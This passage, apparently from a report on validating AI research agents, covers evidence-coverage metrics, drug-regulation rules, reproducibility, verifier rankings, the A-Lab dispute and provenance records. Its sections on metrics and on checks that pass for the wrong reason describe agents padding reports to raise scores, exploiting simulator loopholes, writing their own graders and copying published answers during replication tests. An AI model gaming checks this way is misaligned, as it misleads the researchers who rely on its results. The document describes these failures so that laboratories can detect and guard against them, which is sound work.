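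Rasheed and colleagues propose the metrics and illustrate them with an invented report of three claims from four sources, but they have not shown that agents with high scores produce more reliable research.

### What a coverage of 0.85 leaves out

Suppose the photograph project produces a report with 40 claims, and 34 of them have a complete path to evidence. Coverage is then 34/40, or 0.85. This number does not show whether the six claims without a path are background remarks about image classifiers or include the main finding.

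Coverage also doesn't measure whether the evidence supports the other 34 claims. Suppose these claims have 50 citations, and an expert finds that 40 of the citations support their claims. Soundness is then 0.80. If the ten bad citations belong to ten claims that cite nothing else, only 24 of all 40 claims (60%) have a path to evidence that supports them.

Suppose also that the retrieved papers contradict each other on five points, and the report mentions two of them. Contradiction transparency is then 0.40. Because this metric ignores papers the agent never retrieved, an agent can improve its score by searching narrowly. The objectivity test in the earlier table therefore uses a list of conflicting papers that experts drew up independently.

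The time needed for checking matters too. If an expert takes an average of six minutes to check each sampled claim, checking all 40 would take about four hours. That is worthwhile if the study would have taken a person two weeks, but not if it would have taken a day.

An agent can also raise its coverage without fixing any unsupported claims. If it adds 20 textbook facts with correct citations, coverage rises from 34/40 (0.85) to 54/60 (0.90), but the same six claims remain unsupported. The laboratory should therefore have someone other than the agent divide the report into claims, and should set a separate threshold for the claims that the conclusion depends on.

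A single report is weak evidence of how the agent usually performs. Even if the 40 claims were independent, 34 successes would be consistent with long-run coverage anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Claims in the same report often share sources and mistakes, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. To find out whether an agent reaches 90% coverage, a laboratory would need to test it on many reports.

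### Choosing the threshold

Rasheed and colleagues do not say what scores an agent should reach. They cite an audit of deep research systems that found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. A requirement of 95% soundness would have ruled out every system in that audit, but current performance is a poor guide to what a laboratory needs.

Drug regulators have a more useful procedure. PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, and the European Commission held a joint consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft of PIC/S rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process approves the metrics and acceptance criteria before testing begins. The criteria must require the AI system to perform at least as well as the process it will replace, and they may differ between subgroups of cases. The model's developers must not have had access to the test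 data. The company also records which data it used for testing, when and how many times, and must justify any departure from the test plan.

A research laboratory could adopt most of this approach by scoring ten of its own past papers for coverage and soundness and requiring the agent to do at least as well. If the human papers have a coverage of 0.92, an agent at 0.85 fails. The agent's test reports should answer questions the developers did not use while adjusting it. Getting the baseline is the hard part, because few laboratories have scored their own papers this way. A low score for the human papers would not make the same score safe for an agent, because an agent can produce many more papers.

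Rasheed and colleagues disagree with builders who think all this is unnecessary because ordinary logs are enough or because larger models will make fewer mistakes. They argue that a log shows which programs ran but not why the agent took a result as support for a claim, and that readers need to know the source of a claim even when it is correct. They also argue that checking takes less time than sorting out a bad report. That is plausible, but they have not timed either in a working system. If the agent itself writes the reasoning entries in the graph, these can be as mistaken as the sentences in its report.

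### Matching requirements to the stakes

Applying the strictest requirements to every task would waste experts' time. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) recommends that companies decide how much to validate a computer system by assessing its possible effect on product quality, safety and records. It notes that validation would not be important for a word processor that a company uses only to write its operating procedures.

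The FDA and the European Medicines Agency took a similar approach in January 2026, when they jointly published principles for using AI in drug development. According to Pharmapractice's *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*, a Russian trade report, the principles base how much validation and oversight a system gets on how people use it and how much it could influence clinical or regulatory decisions. Tools that support analysis get basic controls, while models that help plan clinical trials or analyze their results get much stricter ones. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* notes that the principles are not binding.

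A research agent's work needs the least checking when it is a literature summary for a scientist who will read the important papers anyway. Working citations and a spot check of perhaps ten claims may be enough, because she is likely to notice a mistake and can easily correct it. If the summary will appear in a published review, other people will rely on it without reading the sources, so someone should check every claim behind the conclusions, and there should be a second search for contrary studies.

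An analysis that decides which experiment to run next may need only one repeat if the experiment is cheap. If the experiment will use up a rare tissue sample, a person should approve the analysis plan and an independent colleague should rerun the code first. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely people are to notice it in time.

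Requirements for laboratory actions cannot rely on averages, because a robot that exceeds its temperature limit in 1% of heating steps is not safe. It is also hard to show by testing alone that failures are rare enough. If an agent completes 100 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. It is better to require that the heater's controller reject any command above the limit, which the laboratory can test directly by sending such commands.

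The stakes depend on both the type of task and how people use the output. According to Rasheed and colleagues, ChemCrow, a chemistry agent with specialized tools, planned correct syntheses but attributed some of the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. This is a citation error in a summary, but it can become a safety problem if a robot takes a reaction temperature from such a citation. The citation then needs as much checking as the robot's other instructions.

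Human approval is a common requirement for high-stakes steps, but it must itself be tested. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to classify the risk of manufacturing problems. Quality staff approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results by site, they noticed that none of the problems at one site had been rated high-risk. The model was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model rated problems low or medium when words such as "sterile" were absent, including some that should have been rated high-risk.

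The PIC/S draft addresses this weakness by requiring a company that tests a model less because people will review its output to monitor those people's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task. A laboratory using a research agent could add known errors to the reports its reviewers see and count how many they catch. It should also have someone periodically look across many approved results, because reviewers who see one result at a time can miss a pattern like the one in Bhandari's example.

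### Outside rules on records

Few AI-specific laws require a university laboratory to keep an agent's records. The best-known candidate is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (Dumbris, 2026) reported that legislators had provisionally agreed to delay it.

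The delay became law on July 27, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes these as systems for fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and says that AI systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late.

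Most research agents will probably stay outside these rules even after those dates. The AI Act does not apply to systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Because of the word "solely", a company that sells a general-purpose agent both to laboratories and to employers screening job applicants could not easily rely on the exclusion.

The European Commission also has guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024. Under these non-binding guidelines, researchers should take responsibility for the results, state which tools they used substantially and how, and avoid using generative AI for sensitive tasks such as peer review.

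Drug work has much firmer rules. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires companies to validate their systems, restrict access, and keep secure audit trails that automatically record the time of each entry, change or deletion. A change must leave the earlier entry readable. Companies also need written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures.

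The FDA's 2003 guidance limits Part 11 to electronic records that other FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency. A file used only to prepare a submission is not covered unless another regulation requires the company to keep it. The FDA also said it would generally not enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, copying and retention while it reconsidered the rule, though companies must still follow the underlying record-keeping regulations. Part 11 would not normally apply to an agent exploring yeast genes at a university, but it could apply if a company used the same agent in a safety study for a drug application.

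Annex 11 of Europe's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines, covers computerized systems. It applies now, although the European Commission has consulted on a revision. A draft Annex 22 would add rules for AI. It covers only models that always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, a qualified person would have to make sure the model's output is suitable.

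Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. The restriction on language models may also change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026 at which the agency asked experts whether technical safeguards could make such models acceptable. It also asked whether some critical decisions would remain off limits regardless of the safeguards and human oversight in place.

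### Who answers for the work

Journals settled part of the authorship question before research agents became widespread. In 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said that an AI tool cannot be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted the same rule that year and asks authors submitting a paper to disclose how they used AI. Both were responding mainly to chatbots that helped people write, but an agent may also choose the research question and run the experiments.

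Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the rule to these agents. An author has to be answerable for the work. An agent cannot be held morally responsible for what it contributes, so it does not qualify as an author, however much it contributes. Pennock also rejects calling these systems "scientists". The people who use them have a duty to oversee the agent carefully, disclose its contribution accurately, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

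One objection is that this credits people with ideas that came from a machine. Disclosure partly answers it, since a paper can state that an agent proposed the hypothesis without naming the agent as an author. A harder problem is that a scientist may sign a paper she does not understand well enough to defend. Some scientists Ai2 interviewed had related worries. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach, and another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from it.

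A laboratory can turn these duties into requirements too. Before submission, it could require a named author to explain the main analysis to a colleague without the agent's help and to trace five randomly chosen claims to their evidence. If no author can do both, the paper isn't ready to submit. The laboratory could also require the disclosure to name the model and its version, list the steps the agent carried out, and state which of them a person checked.

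## Making results repeatable and independently checked

An agent may reach a different result when run again, even if every claim in its first result can be traced to evidence. Engineers measure the consistency of flight software and reactor controls before putting them into service. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose doing the same for AI agents. They measure four things that an average accuracy score does not: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, still works despite small changes to its instructions and tools, predicts its own failures, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

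### Four meanings of reproducibility

Scientists use the word "reproducible" for at least four different tests of a finished project.

| Test | What someone does | What must stay fixed | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded run | Feeds the stored model responses and tool outputs back through the agent's software, without calling the model again | The complete trace and the version of the agent's software | The record is complete and leads to the reported result |
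| Rerunning the code | Runs the agent's final scripts again without the agent | Code, data snapshot, software environment and random seeds | The reported numbers come from this code and these data |
| Rerunning the agent | Gives the agent the same question and lets it start afresh | Instructions, model version, tools, data snapshot and budget, but not the seeds | The finding probably doesn't depend on a chance choice by the agent |
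| Taking an independent route | Tests the claim with newly written code, and ideally with new data or another method | Only the claim and what will count as agreement | The finding doesn't depend on whatever the new route changed |

The leaking script in the photograph project would pass the first two tests, because a replay and a rerun of the code would both reproduce the inflated accuracy. An agent that started afresh might write a sound script or repeat the mistake. A colleague who wrote her own loading script would probably get a lower score, and could find the leak by investigating the difference.

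The easier tests are still useful because a replay can reveal a missing step, and rerunning the code exposes a number that no program produced. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, part of an engineering handbook at Harvard, advises researchers to read the code behind a result and to log the prompts, code, data versions, seeds and tool outputs that a run depends on.

If a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the agent under the original conditions, but a replay still works because it uses the stored responses. Web searches cause a similar problem because the same query may return different papers a month later. A laboratory that wants to test the agent alone should give it the pages saved from the original run.

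### Why repeated runs differ

A language model may respond differently to the same prompt even when its settings are fixed. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and one for customer service. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but agents still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another.

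Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so random word choice may explain some of the differences between their runs. The hardware can cause more variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the agent's run may then change too.

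Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, but one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a laboratory has to read this score alongside accuracy. Consistency was modest at best across the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions, so a laboratory that reruns an agent should reword the instructions in some of the runs.

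A few matching runs are weak evidence that an agent is consistent. An agent that reaches a given answer only 55% of the time will still reach it in all five runs of a five-run test about once in every 20 tests.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a project takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, all 100 steps will succeed in about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). To raise that to 90%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an agent that is right in 90% of runs will be right five times in a row about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

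Real errors are rarely independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, a computer-operating agent running on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. If the tasks had been equally hard, the 36% figure would imply a success rate of about 90% per attempt, and the agent would almost never have failed the same task ten times, but it did so on about 22% of tasks.

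An average of 90% could therefore mean that an agent always gets nine kinds of analysis right and always gets a tenth wrong. It would be right five times in a row on 90% of the analyses, rather than the 59% expected if each run independently had a 90% chance of being right, but rerunning it would never reveal the errors in the tenth kind.

Errors also become more common as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) studied long decision-making tasks and found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a mistake. Assuming a constant error rate would overstate such an agent's reliability on long projects.

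*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors, but that explanation is doubtful because, at the same overall error rate, clustering the errors leaves more runs without any. For example, if 100 mistakes fall at random across 100 runs of 100 steps each, about 37 runs have none, but if they all fall in one run, the other 99 have none. An error rate that rises during the run better explains the faster decline.

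Correlated errors do more harm when a laboratory treats agreement between runs as evidence. If five independent runs are each right 90% of the time, a majority will be right about 99% of the time. But if all five make the same mistakes because they use the same model, prompt and data, a majority vote is right only 90% of the time, and the runs all agree even when they are wrong.

### Checkpoints and intermediate tests

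A builder can do much better than 37% with the same model by adding *checkpoints*, saved states of the project that have passed a test. Suppose the 100 steps form ten blocks of ten, with a test after each block. If a block fails, the agent returns to the previous checkpoint and tries the block once more. The table shows how often the whole project ends with every step correct, assuming the tests never reject good work.

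| Arrangement | Projects with every step correct |
|---|---|
| No intermediate tests | 37% |
| Tests catch every faulty block, and the second attempt is independent of the first | 91% |
| Tests catch 80% of faulty blocks, and the second attempt is independent | 76% |
| Tests catch every faulty block, but the second attempt always repeats the mistake | 37% |

In the second arrangement, the agent repeats about one block per project on average, so the improvement requires roughly 10% more work. The last arrangement doesn't produce any more correct projects, but the agent stops at a known failure instead of reporting a wrong result. Wang and colleagues' analysis of failed runs showed that this case matters in practice. After a second failure, the agent should therefore ask a person to review the plan.

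The tests should check for specific faults. In the photograph project, a short program could compare the training and test photographs after loading and stop the run if any appeared in both sets. This check would take seconds, while an undetected overlap could waste a whole night of experiments. The program would also need to recognize resized or cropped copies, or the agent could pass the check with nearly identical photographs in both sets.

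### Ranking the verifiers

The value of any such test depends on what does the checking. Ding and colleagues rank verifiers in eight tiers by how sound they are and how hard it is for an agent to pass them without being correct. The table shows five of them, from strongest to weakest.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, checked by a program | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The formal statement may differ from the claim the scientist meant |
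| Executable tests | The program gives acceptable results on the tested inputs | It may fail on other inputs or succeed for the wrong reason |
| Physical measurement or simulation | The sample or simulated system gave this reading | The interpretation, or anything the instrument cannot detect |
| Human judgment | An expert accepts the work | The expert may miss a fault, or the agent's account may mislead her |
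| A model's opinion | A language model rates the work as good | The model may share the agent's mistakes or favor long, fluent answers |

The table leaves out the tiers for source citations and learned scoring models, which rank between measurement and human judgment. It also omits weak signals, such as agreement among agents, which rank just above a model's opinion.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both pair a language model with an automatic evaluator, and their results are credible because the evaluator checks them by running code. If the task is to place as many points as possible on a grid with no three in a straight line, the model writes a program that generates an arrangement. The evaluator then checks every set of three points and counts the points only if the arrangement is valid. The model's explanation of its answer doesn't affect the score. The evaluator can confirm that an arrangement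 of 20 points is valid, but showing that 21 is impossible would require a proof.

Other executable checks leave more room for error. An agent may find an equation that predicts new measurements well, but many other equations could fit the same measurements, so good predictions don't establish that the equation is the true physical law.

A model's opinion ranks lowest, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones, and a 2026 evaluation in which language-model judges were less than 55% accurate and did worst at checking evidence. The judge in *Into the Unknown*, which had a detailed rubric for each problem, did much better, so the task and instructions matter a lot.

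A builder using the ranking should choose the strongest verifier that tests the actual claim. A program's tests may be harder to cheat than a growth experiment, but they cannot establish what a yeast gene does. A single project will usually need several verifiers. For example, an agent that runs a telescope may be right about when to observe, which the instrument can confirm, but wrong about what the spectrum means. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked result can lend undeserved credibility to an unchecked interpretation beside it.

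### What A-Lab made

The dispute over A-Lab shows how this can happen with a physical experiment. A-Lab's robots, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mix and heat powders, then measure the products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with those of candidate structures and chooses one. It then uses a method called Rietveld refinement to adjust the chosen structure so that its pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

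*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton University and University College London then reanalyzed the data. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found errors in 35 of the 36 syntheses that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

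The most common problem, in 24 of the 36, involved how the atoms were arranged. Two metals in a crystal may alternate regularly (an ordered structure) or occupy the same positions at random (a disordered one). The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disordered ones are hard to compute. For these 24 targets, a disordered version of the compound was already known, and Leeman and colleagues found no evidence that A-Lab had made the ordered one. In 18 of the syntheses, some of them among the same 24, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements too poorly to support any conclusion.

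One of A-Lab's targets was an ordered compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Its calculated diffraction pattern was almost identical to that of a disordered compound that chemists had described in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues could explain A-Lab's measurements with the disordered compound and some tin oxide.

A-Lab looked for evidence that its target was present but did not adequately test whether known materials could explain the same diffraction pattern. When two structures produce nearly the same peaks, a good fit to one does not rule out the other. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must show why it explains the evidence better than known ones do, using another kind of measurement if diffraction cannot separate them. Their own analysis was limited to data digitized from the published plots, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive.

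Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab team, posted more data in December 2023 that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, found the approach interesting but said a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the laboratory had made.

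The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 successes from 57 targets and describes another four as inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. Leeman and colleagues examined a slightly different set, which included two syntheses completed with human help. The title no longer contains the word "novel", and the text calls the targets "new to the lab", meaning they were absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe-writing algorithms.

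In the correction, the team does not concede that the 36 syntheses failed. They refined every pattern by hand and report that, for each success, only a model that includes the target fits the data well. They also count a partially disordered version of a target as a success. By that definition, A-Lab could succeed by making a compound that chemists already knew. This is a reasonable standard for a robot that makes materials to order, but not for a claim of discovery. A laboratory should therefore define both "made" and "new" before the robot starts.

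### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

A-Lab's measurements were real, but an agent may also satisfy a check without doing the intended work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that agents are particularly good at finding such loopholes in simulations. For example, an agent designing a battery might discover that the simulator leaves out a reaction that would destroy a real battery. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before an experiment, but not to replace the experiment.

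The risk is greater when the agent builds its own check, as with the completion checker that reported 41 of 41 runs. Ding and colleagues describe systems that generate both tasks and the programs that grade them, with defenses against cheating. These defenses help, but the same gap in a model's understanding can affect both the task and the grader. Even when someone else writes the tests, some should stay where the agent cannot read them.

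A builder can also test the verifier by giving it work that should fail. In the photograph project, a colleague could shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline. Without leakage, the classifier should score no better than chance on the test photographs. If those photographs have leaked into the training set, the classifier can memorize their shuffled labels and score much higher. The equivalent test for a laboratory instrument is to measure a known sample that resembles the expected discovery.

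An apparent replication can similarly mislead, because an agent with internet access may find the original paper and copy its answer. Ding and colleagues report that retrieving answers during tests has inflated agents' scores, even on benchmarks that were sound when released. To keep a replication independent, the laboratory should block the agent's access to the original result and to later papers that cite it.

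### Working without a strong verifier

Some claims have no strong verifier yet. If an agent predicts the outcome of a clinical trial that nobody has run, a reviewer can check its sources and reasoning but not the outcome. Records of past patients can help, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that these records alone show correlations, not causes. The trial may take years and depends on finding enough volunteers.

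The laboratory can still divide the conclusion into parts and check each part as rigorously as possible. Suppose an agent proposes that an existing drug would help patients with a particular mutation. A colleague can rerun the statistics, and a chemist can measure whether the drug binds to the mutated protein. The claim that patients would benefit is still a hypothesis, and the report should say so. Before running a small follow-up experiment, the laboratory can also write down which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it.

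When expert judgment is the main check, each expert should assess the evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion or the other experts' opinions. It also helps to combine methods that are likely to fail in different ways, such as a statistical analysis and a laboratory assay. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same papers can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

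An agent's stated confidence is a poor way to decide which results need checking. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but their ability to separate successes from failures had not noticeably improved on the general-assistant benchmark and had worsened in some of the newest models.

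A laboratory might ask a second agent to replicate the first one's finding, but agents can't yet do this reliably. In several 2026 benchmarks that Ding and colleagues cite, agents had to rediscover a published result without seeing the paper, and the best agents succeeded between a few percent and about 20% of the time. If an agent fails to replicate a finding, the agent may well be at fault. Before relying on it, the laboratory should test it on several findings known to be true and several known to be false, and count how often it gets each kind right.

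## Recording the provenance of data, code and results

Anyone who wants to rerun an agent's analysis, or test its claim in another way, needs to know which data, programs and model the agent used. File names such as "results_final_2" are little help, and an agent can produce hundreds of files overnight. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance. Systems that keep different kinds of records can export them in PROV and combine them. Recent designs for research agents extend the vocabulary.

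### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a physical sample or an idea. An *activity*, such as a program run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It may be a person, an organization or software, so both a research agent and the scientist who started it count as agents in PROV.

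Relations connect these types:

| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity | The training run used the photographs |
| was generated by | An entity to the activity that produced it | The result file was generated by the training run |
| was derived from | An entity to an earlier entity that influenced it | The figure was derived from the result file |
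| was associated with | An activity to an agent | The training run was associated with the research agent |
| acted on behalf of | An agent to another agent | The research agent acted on behalf of the scientist |

The first three relations point from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can start with a result and work backward.

An activity can use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter may mix a color and never put it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. PROV has no rule for deciding when one entity influenced another. When an agent opens sixty papers and then writes a plan, software can automatically record that the agent opened the papers, but not which of them shaped the plan.

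W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example in which a blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She traces the chart's provenance record back to the step that grouped the data by region. That step looks correct, so she examines the government dataset behind it and finds that one zip code is missing. The agency publishes a corrected dataset as a new entity, labeled a revision of the old one, and the chart company draws a new chart. Because the old dataset and chart keep their own entries, Betty can tell which data each chart used. If the agency had reused the old entry, the record would have connected the faulty chart to the corrected data.

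### Tracing a figure back to its data

Suppose the main figure in the photograph project compares the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal of mislabeled photographs, and the agent asked a language model which photographs to remove. The graph for this figure has four activities:

| Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | raw-photos, clean.py | clean-photos |
| Model call | clean-photos, prompt | flagged-list |
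| Training and testing | clean-photos, flagged-list, train.py | results.csv |
| Plotting | results.csv, plot.py | figure-2 |

A reader starts at figure-2, which the plotting activity produced from results.csv. That file came from training and testing, where the path splits. One branch leads through the flagged list to the model call and its prompt, and the other goes directly to the cleaned photographs. Both eventually reach the cleaning script and the raw photographs.

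A short query can do this automatically. In SPARQL, a language for searching such graphs, it looks like this (without the opening lines that define the abbreviations):

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?source
WHERE {
  ex:figure-2 (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?source .
}
```

The part in parentheses goes from an entity to the activity that generated it, then to whatever that activity used. The plus sign repeats this pair of steps one or more times. The query returns all eight entities behind the figure: the result file, the raw and cleaned photographs, the flagged list, the prompt and the three scripts.

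If the laboratory discovers that the raw photographs were faulty, it can reverse the query, putting a variable at the start and raw-photos at the end, to list everything the agent made from them. Developers don't have to write the graph by hand, since libraries such as prov, for Python, have functions for creating each type of entry.

The graph shows where the figure came from, but not whether it supports the paper's claim that removing mislabeled photographs improves accuracy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, notes that PROV cannot directly express "supports" or "contradicts". Those relations depend on the content of the evidence and the claim, so connecting a paper's sentences to its results requires additional links.

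### Adding prompts and responses

Because a research agent chooses many of its own steps, its provenance should include what led to each choice. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV for this purpose. Their main additions fit under the three original types:

| PROV type | PROV-AGENT classes | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AIAgent | The AI system responsible for an action |
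| Activity | Campaign, Workflow, Task | Conventional work at different levels of detail |
| Activity | AgentTool, AIModelInvocation | One use of a tool, and one call to a model |
| Entity | Prompt, ResponseData, AIModel | What the model received and returned, and the model's name, provider and settings |
| Entity | DomainData | Scientific data, including the agent's decisions |
| Entity | SchedulingData, TelemetryData | Where a task ran, and how much computing power it used |

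The system captures tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to functions in outside programs. Every MCP tool has defined inputs and outputs, so tool calls are a convenient place to record what happened. A developer adds one line of code, called a decorator, above the tool's definition. Each time the tool runs, the decorator records its inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. A separate wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response and the model's name and settings. If the tool called the model, the system also links the tool run to the model call.

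Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow for metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, and a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next one. A program scores the options, and the agent uses GPT-4o to choose among them. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice could affect many later layers.

Users could use the resulting graph to trace a decision back to the first sensor data, or to see which options and scores the agent had when it chose a setting for layer 2. They could also retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, find the later steps that decision influenced, and follow faulty data from its origin to its effects.

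The evaluation is preliminary. The test workflow imitated one still in development and had no live connection between the sensors and the simulation. Souza and colleagues show that the graph can answer their questions, but they don't measure how many steps the system missed, how much it slowed the work, or whether people found errors faster with it. In the hallucination example, the user already knows which decision was wrong. The graph also records the model's response as the reasoning behind its decision, although the response may not reflect what produced that decision.

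Adding decorators requires access to the agent's code. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs dependencies afterward from the chronological log. That could help with a run that nobody set up to record provenance, but the links are less certain. If a log lists a search followed by a calculation, the order alone doesn't show whether the calculation used the search results.

### Decisions by other kinds of models

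Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, argues that decisions made by other kinds of models need a record too, because they can change the course of a project just as much as a language model's. For example, a drug-screening project might use a *surrogate*, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation, to choose which compounds to simulate in full. A classifier might choose which images to discard. Neither has a written prompt or response to save.

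An ordinary provenance graph may show that simulation B followed a prediction, but not why B ran instead of simulation C. To explain that, the record must include the version of the model, the exact input after any preprocessing, the output with its uncertainty, and the rule that turned the output into an action. Suppose a classifier in the photograph project removes every photograph whose label has less than a 20% chance of being correct. Lowering the threshold to 15% would leave more photographs in the training set and might change the result, but a reader couldn't determine the threshold from the list of removed photographs.

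IMPECCABLE, a drug-discovery system in Alnasir's review, uses machine learning to narrow a huge set of compounds before running physics calculations that require much more computation. A promising compound that the model wrongly rejects never reaches those calculations, so the later results cannot reveal the mistake. In DeepDriveMD, which simulates the motion of molecules, the model that picks the next simulations is trained on data from earlier ones. When a model keeps learning during a project like this, the record of each decision has to identify the version of the model that made it.

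Alnasir's review makes a conceptual argument and does not test whether such records help scientists find errors. The records could become very large if a system wrote a full entry for each of a million compounds, but a laboratory can avoid this by storing the model, preprocessing code and threshold once and keeping all the scores in a single file. If a model only computes a value in a fixed sequence of steps, and its output doesn't affect what runs next, recording its version and input is enough.

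### Identifying exact versions

A *content hash* identifies a file's contents, which a file name cannot do because an agent can overwrite the file and keep the name. The hash is a short code that a program computes from the whole file, and even a one-character change produces a different code. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters regardless of the file's size. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, their contents are almost certainly identical.

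*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that uses hashes to catch outdated references. Suppose its agent writes a note about a figure, fixes a bug, and redraws the figure under the same name. The note still points to the right file name but describes the old image. The application detects that the figure has changed since the agent wrote the note and marks the reference as stale. Somebody could still replace both a file and its recorded hash, so the log also needs protection.

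A materials laboratory in China found that it had lost information by not keeping such details. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, compared 26 numbers that people had entered by hand in six studies with what the laboratory's software extracted from the attached instrument files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and for the other nine the software extracted no comparable quantity. In one study, the notebook gave a coating's hardness as 14.1 gigapascals, but the software extracted 8.97 from the stored file.

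Nobody could tell from the database why the hardness values differed. Someone might have changed the file, updated the software or selected different measurements within the file. The notebook did not record which software version produced a number, and 62% of its files had no hash.

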